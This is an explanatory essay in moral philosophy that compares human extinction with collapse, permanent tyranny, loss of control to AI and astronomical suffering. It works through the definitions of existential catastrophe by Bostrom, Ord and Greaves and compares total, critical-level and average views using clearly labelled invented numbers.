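# Is anything worse than human extinction? How extinction ranks against collapse, tyranny, loss of control to AI, and mass suffering

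## What are the outcomes, and what does ranking them require?

Human extinction is the premature end of humanity, whether through war, disease, natural disaster or a technology that people fail to control. Most people who consider it count it among the worst things that could happen. Writers on global risks also discuss other lasting disasters, in which civilization collapses and never recovers, a single dictatorship rules the world permanently, artificial intelligence (AI) takes control from humans, or the future contains suffering on a vast scale. In all of these cases, people or other minds go on living. Whether such survival would be better or worse than extinction, and by how much, is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

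Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad, and why. Mogensen (2023) surveys their views in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Some hold that extinction would be a tragedy because so many good lives would never begin. Others hold that humanity is valuable in its own right and that we ought to conserve it. Derek Parfit (2011) leaned towards thinking that the good in future history would outweigh the bad, but did not claim to have shown it. David Benatar (2006) argued that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

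### The outcomes in plain words

In this report, "extinction" means the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life, with no successors that carry on what mattered about us. The definition mentions successors because the end of the human species may not be the end of humanity. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the concept is less clear than it seems, and what we take it to mean depends on what we value about human beings. Mogensen describes a case in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds descended from scans of human brains run on computers and are still much like us in their psychology. Few would call that extinction in the sense that worries people. The definition includes "premature" because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe makes some end inevitable.

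A collapse is the loss of industrial civilization. If later generations rebuild it, the collapse takes lives and time but leaves the long future open. If humanity survives but never rebuilds, the collapse is called unrecovered. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence, which never regains advanced technology. She also describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, leaving most future people in very poor conditions. That is a case of lock-in, an event after which people can no longer realistically change some set of values, institutions or rulers.

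Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. In the most discussed version, AI systems end up in charge. Disempowered people might live miserably or in great comfort.

In a mediocre future, civilization lasts and grows without any obvious catastrophe, but achieves only a small part of what it could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that this might happen if, for example, a rich and peaceful society treats enormous numbers of conscious digital beings as mere software. Astronomical suffering is suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far, and an s-risk is the risk of it. A near-best future achieves most of the value of the best attainable future.

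### Which is worse, and how much worse

An ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst, while a measure also gives the size of the gaps between them. Much of the dispute about extinction depends on this distinction, which is easy to miss.

The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom (2013) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. It is undisputed that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst, but Parfit asked which gap is bigger. He believed most people would choose the gap between peace and the 99% war. He thought the gap between the 99% war and the 100% war was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history.

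Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. The last 1% of a population of eight billion is 80 million people. If we count those future lives as lost along with the 80 million, nearly all of the loss is lives that would never begin. Someone who rejects that way of counting can accept Parfit's ordering and still think that the first 99% of the deaths matter most.

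Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of futures using choices between gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They compare a guaranteed future with a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and extinction in the near term. If the gamble is better, the near-best future is more than twice as good as the guaranteed one. Adjusting the odds until the two options are equally good shows where the guaranteed future falls on the scale.

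This only works for moral views that meet four conditions. The view must be able to compare any two gambles. Its comparisons must be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both gambles must not reverse the comparison. And no outcome can be so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else in a gamble. A lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering, violates the last condition. It can still rank outcomes, but not on a single scale of this kind.

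### Adding up welfare

The simplest way to measure outcomes is to add up how well lives go. This requires a welfare zero point, the level at which a life is neither worth living nor worth not living for the person who lives it. Lives above that level add to the total, and lives below it subtract from it.

It is hard to locate the point below which a life is not worth living. Mogensen's example is the broiler chicken. Many people believe that these birds' lives fall below it, given the crowding, the sores and the filthy litter. Norwood and Lusk, who reviewed the conditions, disagree, noting that the birds have ample food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. If careful observers can disagree about whether these birds' lives are worth living, judging a life under some future dictatorship will be no easier.

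Given a zero point for welfare, the total view holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord similarly plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length. Other things equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good. This approach assumes that value can be added up and that each bit of it belongs to a particular time. The total view fits these assumptions, and so does a critical-level view, on which adding a life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. A view that ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives does not fit, because the value of adding a life in one century then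 depends on how people fare in all the others.

Because nobody knows which future will happen, survival is, in Mogensen's phrase, "a kind of gamble". Gambles are usually valued by their expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies this method to the length of the future. Population grows or shrinks at a steady rate until extinction and is zero afterwards. If the chance of extinction in each period is M, the chance that the end comes in period T is (1 − M)^T × M. For each possible end date, the model adds up the welfare of everyone born by then, and it averages these sums, weighted by their probabilities. If the population stays constant and the chance of extinction is 1% per century, the expected length of the future is 100 centuries. If the population grows fast enough relative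 to the risk of extinction, the expected value is infinite, which is not much help in ranking outcomes.

Some theories give extra weight to the worst possibilities instead of using expected value. Greaves notes that people who prefer another rule can substitute it for expected value in her definitions.

### Why extinction stands at zero

If no one lives after a certain date, there is no later welfare to add, so the total from then on is zero. The welfare of everyone who lived before doesn't affect the comparison, because Mogensen and others compare only possible worlds that share our actual past. If the past has value P and the human future has value F, survival gives P + F and extinction gives P + 0, so the difference is F whatever P is. Whether it was good that life on Earth ever began, which Schopenhauer doubted, is a separate question.

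Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. Since that is a difference between two outcomes, it needs no special zero on the overall scale of value, just as a hill's height above its valley doesn't depend on where sea level is. The definition treats painless extinction as zero, so it leaves out the billions of terrible deaths that an actual extinction would probably involve. On the total view, the harm of those deaths is small compared with the value of a long and good future, but it might not be if the future would be short or barely positive.

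Ranking extinction also requires choosing what to compare it with. Mogensen borrows a point from Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of death. When a young woman is killed by a bus, we measure her loss against the life she would have had without the accident, not against a life in which the bus crippled her and she died a few weeks later. If we treat extinction by pandemic the same way, we compare it with a world that never had the pandemic, which leaves out much of the risk that humanity would survive in a ruined, half-collapsed state. That is reasonable for judging how bad extinction would be, but it is less helpful to someone deciding about a measure that might turn an extinction into a collapse, who needs to compare those two directly.

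The value of the world after human extinction may not be zero if other beings remain. Ord's curve drops to zero at extinction, and he explained why in a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post also called *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He wants the curve to track only the value that people affect through their choices, and the zero keeps the analysis manageable. He granted that if the curve also included humanity's effects on other beings, it might not stay at zero after we are gone.

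Human extinction would also affect other animals. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human being would probably spare most distantly related species, and that people currently crowd other species out. Studies from 2014 and 2015 found that land vertebrates had declined in number by an average of 28% over forty years, and marine vertebrates by 22%. So the value of survival relative to extinction is F plus the welfare that animals have alongside us, minus the welfare they would have without us. If wild animals mostly have lives worth living, their flourishing in our absence counts in favour of extinction, but if most of their lives fall below the welfare zero point, our crowding them out counts in favour of survival. Mogensen gives arguments for both views and calls the evidence contestable.

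Successors would also move the value of the world after us away from zero. It would be above zero if that world contained AI systems with good lives of their own or another intelligent species that evolved later, and below zero if it contained minds that mostly suffered.

### One set of invented numbers

The figures in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Each outcome has an amount of life, in arbitrary units, and a level of happiness and suffering per unit. The net total is the amount of life multiplied by the difference between happiness and suffering, so a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness (the symmetric view). For the mediocre future, that is 1,000 × (5 − 4.5) = 500. The table leaves out animals and successors, so extinction has a total of zero.

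| Outcome | Amount of life | Happiness per unit | Suffering per unit | Net total | Shortfall from flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | +8,000 | 0 |
| Recovered collapse | 990 | 9 | 1 | +7,920 | 80 |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | 10 | 5 | 4 | +10 | 7,990 |
| Harsh totalitarianism | 100 | 4 | 3 | +100 | 7,900 |
| Brutal totalitarianism | 100 | 3 | 5 | −200 | 8,200 |
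| Comfortable powerlessness | 10 | 8 | 1 | +70 | 7,930 |
| Mediocre future | 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | +500 | 7,500 |
| Astronomical suffering | 1,000 | 1 | 9 | −8,000 | 16,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | – | – | 0 | 8,000 |

Harsh totalitarianism ranks above comfortable powerlessness because it contains ten times as much life, even though each unit of that life has a net value of only 1, compared with 7 under comfortable powerlessness. This looks odd, and anyone who finds it absurd can attribute it to the invented amounts of life or take it as a reason to doubt the total view.

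Each outcome in the table can be judged by where it falls relative to zero and by how far it falls short of flourishing. Permanent pre-industrial survival, at +10, is better than extinction, at 0, but it still loses 7,990 of the 8,000 units that extinction would lose. Brutal totalitarianism is worse than extinction, but its shortfall is only 2.5% larger. Someone who called both outcomes "about as bad as extinction" would be right about the shortfall but would miss that one is better than extinction and the other is worse.

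These totals can be expressed as gambles. The mediocre future, at +500, is worth the same as a 1 in 16 chance of flourishing with extinction otherwise. For outcomes below zero, extinction becomes the guaranteed option. On these numbers, certain extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 in 41 chance of flourishing and a 40 in 41 chance of brutal totalitarianism. A gamble between flourishing and astronomical suffering would need at least even odds of flourishing to be as good as extinction.

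Counting animals can change whether an outcome ranks above or below extinction, even if the human figures stay the same. Harsh totalitarianism would rank below extinction if the animals it displaced would have had more than 100 units of net welfare. Brutal totalitarianism would rank above extinction if it prevented more than 200 units of net suffering among animals.

If the only question is whether extinction is worth preventing, what matters is the position relative to zero. Someone with limited money who must choose between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which we survive also needs to consider the shortfalls. William MacAskill draws a similar line in *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He separates "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing",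 the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. He thinks, roughly, that our chance of surviving exceeds 80% but that the future we should then expect is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. That would leave more room to improve flourishing than survival.

Fractions like these are easy to misread. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one can sound barren or neutral, even though our own world without any of its harm and pain might be worth about that little.

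## Why do definitions of existential catastrophe put extinction and bad survival together?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that causes extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. The second part of this definition includes many futures in which humanity survives. Of the eight outcomes in the table that fall short of flourishing, all except the recovered collapse would count. On the invented numbers, four of those seven are better than extinction and two are worse.

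### Death and the life sentence

The grouping goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the concept of existential risk. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk endurable if people could recover from the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them so badly that they could no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples of terminal outcomes were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

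The category of existential catastrophe rests on an analogy with a single life. A prisoner may much prefer a life sentence to execution, but either one ends the life he hoped to lead. Permanence matters a great deal. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorted existential risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. In the first class, humanity goes extinct before reaching that point. In the second, permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there, because civilization collapses for good, progress levels off, or collapse and recovery keep repeating. In the third, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value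 it could have, and nobody can put this right later. One of his examples is a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and arguably no one to enjoy it. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but we can't say whether a realization is flawed without deciding what is valuable. The flawed class is also very broad, since it includes both the mediocre future, at +500 in the table, and astronomical suffering, at −8,000.

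Bostrom acknowledges the gap between those two outcomes only in an endnote to the 2013 paper. His scale of severity ends at "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. He notes that some states are much worse than nonexistence on some theories of value, and that one could extend the scale to "hellish" severity, but he does not explore the idea.

### From lost potential to lost expected value

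Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, dropped the separate mention of extinction and defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction counts because it would destroy that potential. He groups the catastrophes by what they lock us into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". He says that his focus on humanity isn't meant to leave out the value of animals, successors to our species or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

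In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test the definitions with two stories about totalitarianism. In the first, a regime takes over the Earth and prevents all rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, though the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. In the second story, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, and if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

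Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On this definition, humanity can suffer more than one such catastrophe. Suppose harsh totalitarianism, worth +100 in the table, has a 5% chance of giving way to flourishing, worth +8,000. The expected value is 0.05 × 8,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 495. If that chance later disappears, the expected value falls to 100, a loss of about 80%. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises sharply. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and think the origin of life was probably one.

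### What "potential" could mean

Greaves argues that the definition of existential catastrophe in terms of potential becomes the definition in terms of expected value once we say what potential is.

We might define humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. A less fanciful problem appears in a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this definition the takeover has destroyed no potential. With the table's numbers, the best remaining future is still worth 8,000, but the expected value under the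 harsh regime is only 179.

The natural fix is to count only futures that are realistically possible, but it is better to weight each future by its probability, which gives us expected value. Whether a future is realistic depends on its probability, and once we take probabilities into account, there is no good reason to use a cut-off instead.

Greaves also considers a definition of potential that Ord had discussed: the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects it because what makes many events catastrophic is that we don't expect humanity to act well afterward. Permanent dictatorship is one example, and a definition that assumes ideal conduct would not count it as a catastrophe.

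Her argument against the best-future reading seems right, but the change alters some verdicts, especially on the mediocre future. A mediocre future always loses 94% of the value of flourishing, while its loss relative to what we expected depends on how optimistic we were. If flourishing and the mediocre future were equally likely, the expected value was 4,250, and an event that settled us in the mediocre future would lose 88% of it. If flourishing had only a 2% chance, the expected value was 650 and the loss would be 23%. A pessimist could then see the mediocre future as a disappointment that was coming anyway. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the related point that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe.

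### Extinction as the measuring rod

Greaves accepts that premature extinction is a useful concept in its own right but thinks it leaves out too much. Besides collapse and dictatorship, she mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't hasten extinction. These cases all involve a huge fall in the size or welfare of the future population, and so in total welfare.

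She therefore uses extinction as a benchmark, and counts any event that is nearly as bad or worse. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V, C] > α × (E[V] − E[V, X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the world as things stand, E[V, C] is its expected value if C happens, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the loss from C. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss that C must exceed. Greaves says either 90% or 50% would do for α. If the expected value of the future is 4,250, a takeover that left us with harsh totalitarianism would lose 4,150, or about 98% of the loss from extinction, which exceeds both thresholds. Being settled in the mediocre future would lose 88%, which exceeds only the lower one.

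The phrase "if C happens" needs a more precise definition, and this matters most for catastrophes that people survive. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance forms, and people expect to win. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has made its rule permanent. Then the public finds out. If we revise our probabilities in the ordinary way, by conditioning on the discovery, expected value drops sharply at that moment, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this conclusion is defensible but would prefer to avoid it, since the discovery only reveals a disaster that the takeover had already caused.

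Her solution is counterfactual imaging. We ask what would follow if C were to happen, holding fixed everything that C does not cause, instead of what we should believe on learning that C has happened. A diagnosis is evidence that a patient is ill, but it does not make the patient ill. Similarly, discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so imaging on the discovery does not change the probability of lock-in. Imaging on the takeover, by contrast, gives the large loss we would expect.

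Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on which probabilities are used to calculate expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, so the regime's permanence counts even if nobody has evidence of it. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports, because there are objective chances at many levels of description, from chemistry to politics, and it is unclear which to use. A problem with this choice is that once everybody knows about a dictatorship, the evidence already includes it, so supposing that it happened no longer lowers expected value. One answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence available before it occurred.

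Greaves's third case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", concerns permanence. In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than we expect to live in all the time after 2200, and tortures every one of them throughout their lives. Then the sadist dies and things return to normal. In the table's units, 1,000 units of life at the level of astronomical suffering, followed by the whole flourishing future, come to −8,000 + 8,000 = 0. On the symmetric view, that is exactly as bad as extinction. The formula would count this case, but Greaves's preferred definition leaves it out because it requires a permanent loss. She excludes it for a practical reason. The disasters that people actually worry about depress welfare across the whole future, and she regards a brief, enormous spike of suffering as unrealistic. Excluding the case doesn't imply that it would be any less bad.

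### What the grouping assumes

These definitions group extinction with bad survival only if the future we expect is very good. For example, if extinction is worth 0 and permanent pre-industrial survival is worth 10, such survival loses almost as much value as extinction when the expected future is worth 8,000, but only half as much when it is worth 20.

The grouping also treats good that never comes about as a loss on a par with harm that people suffer. Bostrom is fairly direct about this. For simplicity, he assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Some person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so people who never come to exist lose nothing. Someone who holds such a view would not count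 painless extinction and a future full of torture as the same kind of loss.

Finally, extinction works as a benchmark only if it is very bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity and says that it is controversial because of disputes about population ethics, the weight of suffering and what humans do to other animals. Without this assumption, the formula goes badly wrong. Suppose the brutal regime already rules and there is a 1% chance of escape to flourishing. The expected value is 0.01 × 8,000 − 0.99 × 200 = −118, so extinction would be an improvement. With α at 90%, the right side of the formula is about −106. A sneeze changes nothing, so its loss is 0. Because 0 is greater than −106, the sneeze counts as an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a "loss" of −118, does not.

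Greaves says that people who doubt that extinction would be bad would need some other benchmark. For example, she suggests that those who doubt it because of the harm we do to animals could count only the intrinsic value of human lives. The concept of existential catastrophe is still useful to these people, since most of them would presumably want it to cover a permanent dictatorship.

### One label on both sides of zero

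The table below gives the earlier shortfalls from flourishing as percentages. The last column gives the class in Bostrom's scheme that seems to fit best. Totalitarianism could fit either of two classes, depending on whether the regime blocks technology or perfects it.

| Outcome | Compared with extinction | Loss from flourishing | Bostrom's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered collapse | Better | 1% | None |
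| Mediocre future | Better | 94% | Flawed realization |
| Harsh totalitarianism | Better | 99% | Stagnation or flawed realization |
| Comfortable powerlessness | Better | 99% | Flawed realization |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | Better | 99.9% | Permanent stagnation |
| Extinction | – | 100% | Human extinction |
| Brutal totalitarianism | Worse | 102.5% | Stagnation or flawed realization |
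| Astronomical suffering | Worse | 200% | Flawed realization |

Grouping extinction with bad survival makes sense for identifying disasters in which we would lose nearly everything, but it is a poor guide to choosing between them. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes, is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It gives no reason to prefer comfortable powerlessness to astronomical suffering, since both count as failures.

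Some people also wrongly take the label to mean extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means.

### Does the category mix up suffering and absence?

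An empty universe contains nothing good and nothing bad. Anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering will find it strange to put such a universe in the same category as one full of torture, and stranger still to treat the two as comparable failures. Even on the symmetric view, they are 8,000 units apart in the table, as far apart as flourishing and extinction.

The definitions can partly accommodate this objection. They don't imply that all existential catastrophes are equally bad, and Greaves's formula sets a minimum loss but no maximum. The concept of a suffering risk can also be used alongside them, and the post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats existential and suffering catastrophes as distinct concepts that overlap. But a threshold still doesn't distinguish among the outcomes past it, and Ord's phrase "little or no value" fits a bleak or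 empty world much better than one whose value is far below zero.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom from the other direction, for defining existential catastrophe so narrowly that it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering without ending or permanently crippling humanity. The definition excludes these disasters deliberately. The criticism would be a fair objection to anyone who concluded that they matter little.

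### Does the category smuggle in an ethic?

Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that the definitions commit the whole field to a contested set of values. They call this set the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being), transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond the present human form), and a strong priority for the long-run future. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. They admit that unpopularity doesn't show a view is wrong, but they worry about relying on one unrepresentative view to decide which risks everyone should run.

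Their best example compares extinction in a nuclear war with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme counts both as existential catastrophes, and the table helps to show why. Even if the 10 units of pre-industrial life were as happy as life in the flourishing future, the total would be only 80, still a loss of 99%, because there would be a hundredth as much life. Someone who cares more about how people live together than about how many people there are will not see that as a catastrophe.

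One reply is that the definition by expected value leaves the values open, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about. Someone who prizes equality can include it in the formula, and the billion peaceful years may then involve very little loss of value. So the objection applies most strongly to Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation, because a future belongs to that class if it fails to reach technological maturity, however good life is.

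Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and argue that abstract definitions tend to hide values rather than remove them. They observe that *The Precipice* leaves "potential" open in theory but devotes much of its last chapter to expansion into space. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. But Cremer and Kemp argue that we can't tell which futures threaten our potential until we have some idea of what it is. This difficulty is real, but it is smaller for futures that nearly everyone would reject, and they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would condemn.

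They also complain that nobody has said how large a loss must be, or how likely it must be to last forever, before it counts. Greaves accepts that α is vague and thinks it should be, because the concept is vague too. That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher marking out a topic, but less satisfying for someone who has to produce a risk assessment that others can repeat.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying how catastrophes and extinction might happen separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Greaves is not persuaded that the definition itself should avoid evaluative terms, but in practice her approach is close to theirs. She would keep the concept evaluative and use it to prompt separate, less value-laden studies of the events that seem most likely to fall under it.

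### A catastrophe that might be for the best

In 2002 Bostrom came close to saying that extinction is bad by definition. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary end should not count as an existential disaster. He took the definition to assume implicitly that being alive is no worse than not existing.

By 2013 he had changed his position. He now counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though some would be relatively benign on some theories of value. His definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, though he says it is reasonable to suppose so in most cases. He also says that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial, if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred. On the invented numbers, an extinction that prevented astronomical suffering that was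 otherwise certain would be a gain of 8,000.

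## When is survival worse than extinction if happiness and suffering count equally?

Extinction could be for the best only if some futures are worse than no future at all. On the symmetric view, where a unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness, the simplest way to find these futures is to check whether total suffering exceeds total happiness. But theories that agree about how well each life goes can still disagree about how to combine those lives into the value of a whole future.

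Take a future with N lives and an average welfare of w. The total view values it at

N × w

so survival is worse than extinction only if w is negative, meaning that the future contains more suffering than happiness.

A critical-level view picks a level c, above zero, and subtracts it from the welfare of each life before adding up:

N × (w − c)

Survival is then worse than extinction whenever w is below c, even if everyone alive is glad to be.

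The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, including people in the past. If the past contains P lives with an average welfare of p, survival has the value

(P × p + N × w) / (P + N)

and extinction has the value p. Survival is worse whenever w is below p.

The table applies these formulas to the invented futures, with a critical level of 2 and a past of 100 units of life at a net welfare of 2. The calculations assume that all lives are equally long, so a unit of life always stands for the same number of lives.

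| Outcome | Average welfare (w) | Total view | Critical level of 2 | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 8 | +8,000 | +6,000 | 7.45 |
| Recovered collapse | 8 | +7,920 | +5,940 | 7.45 |
| Mediocre future | 0.5 | +500 | −1,500 | 0.64 |
| Harsh totalitarianism | 1 | +100 | −100 | 1.50 |
| Comfortable powerlessness | 7 | +70 | +50 | 2.45 |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | 1 | +10 | −10 | 1.91 |
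| Extinction | – | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Brutal totalitarianism | −2 | −200 | −400 | 0.00 |
| Astronomical suffering | −8 | −8,000 | −10,000 | −7.09 |

On the total view, only brutal totalitarianism and astronomical suffering are worse than extinction. On the other two views, so are pre-industrial survival, harsh totalitarianism and the mediocre future, even though the average life in each of these three is worth living. Those two views agree here, but they would not for every possible past. For example, if average welfare in the invented past were below 1, pre-industrial survival and harsh totalitarianism would raise the average, so they would rank above extinction on the average view.

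### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The usual objection to the total view is that it can rank drab futures too high. For any population of people with wonderful lives, it ranks some much larger population higher, even though every life there is barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. On the invented numbers, a mediocre future sixteen times the size of the one in the table would be worth 8,000, the same as flourishing, and any larger one would be better. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has some reason to distrust the mediocre future's +500 as well, since it also comes from adding up many slight surpluses.

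Many defenders of the total view accept the repugnant conclusion. Nearly everyone allows some trade of quality for quantity. *Population Ethics* gives the example that our world of about 8 billion people is better than a world with a single person who is slightly better off. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that our revulsion at the larger trade in the repugnant conclusion comes from biases. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, points to the impossibility theorems that several philosophers have proved. These show that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on some list of attractive ones. Each list includes a ban on the repugnant conclusion or a close relative, so accepting the conclusion avoids all the theorems at once. That is a considerable advantage, but it shows only that the total view is consistent with the other conditions, not that it is true.

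Another reply, which Mogensen discusses, changes what the total view adds up. It divides a life's welfare into higher goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, and ordinary pleasure and pain. We add up each part separately and compare the higher goods first, so no number of lives with only slight pleasures can outweigh a single life rich in higher goods.

### Lives worth living that make the world worse

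A critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion more simply, because lives barely worth living then make an outcome worse. It also favours long lives. With a critical level of 2, one life with a lifetime welfare of 10 contributes 8, while two shorter lives with a welfare of 5 each contribute 6 in total.

For the same reason, the results depend on the assumption that lives are equally long. If pre-industrial people lived half as long, their 10 units would hold 20 short lives with a welfare of 0.5 each, and the value of that future would fall from −10 to −30. Mogensen gives an extreme case, taken from Robin Hanson's description of an economy run by emulated minds, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. Copies that exist for minutes or hours and do a single task do most of the work. However pleasant those hours are, a copy's whole life presumably contains too little welfare to reach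 any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Such a future might be very good on the total view but would be a disaster on a critical-level view.

The main objection to critical levels is the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are. In the table, for example, brutal totalitarianism (−400) ranks above the mediocre future (−1,500). Each unit of life under the brutal regime falls further below the critical level, but the mediocre future contains ten times as many units below it. Brutal totalitarianism ranks higher whenever the critical level is above about 0.78.

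Lowering the critical level brings back the original problem. Greaves explains that if the level is low, a vast population just above it, in lives barely worth living, can be better than any population of wonderful lives, while a high level makes the sadistic conclusion worse. She uses "the weak repugnant conclusion" for the claim that enough lives just above the critical level can be better than any other population. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that any ranking that rules out one relative of the sadistic conclusion and meets a few other conditions must accept the weak repugnant conclusion. The usual reply is that this conclusion isn't repugnant if the critical level is high enough, because a life just above that level is then fairly good.

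In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley (2022) describes two lives that are the same except that one has a gumdrop's worth less pleasure and a hangnail's worth more pain. Suppose the critical level, the welfare above which adding a life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse, falls between them. Then enough of the slightly better lives are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse ones are worse than any population of awful lives. With a critical level of 2, for example, 600,000 units of life at 2.01 are as good as flourishing, and a million units at 1.99 are as bad as astronomical suffering. This seems a serious difficulty for anyone ranking futures, since nobody could estimate a future population's welfare that precisely.

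### Incomparable with extinction

Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's remark that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many people share this intuition, but it is hard to say what "neutral" means. It cannot mean that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. John Broome points out that we might add someone with a welfare of 5, or the same person with a welfare of 100. If each were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two would be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

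Critical-range views avoid this by using a range of critical levels instead of a single one. In Thornley's formulation, one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every critical level in the range. If neither population is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

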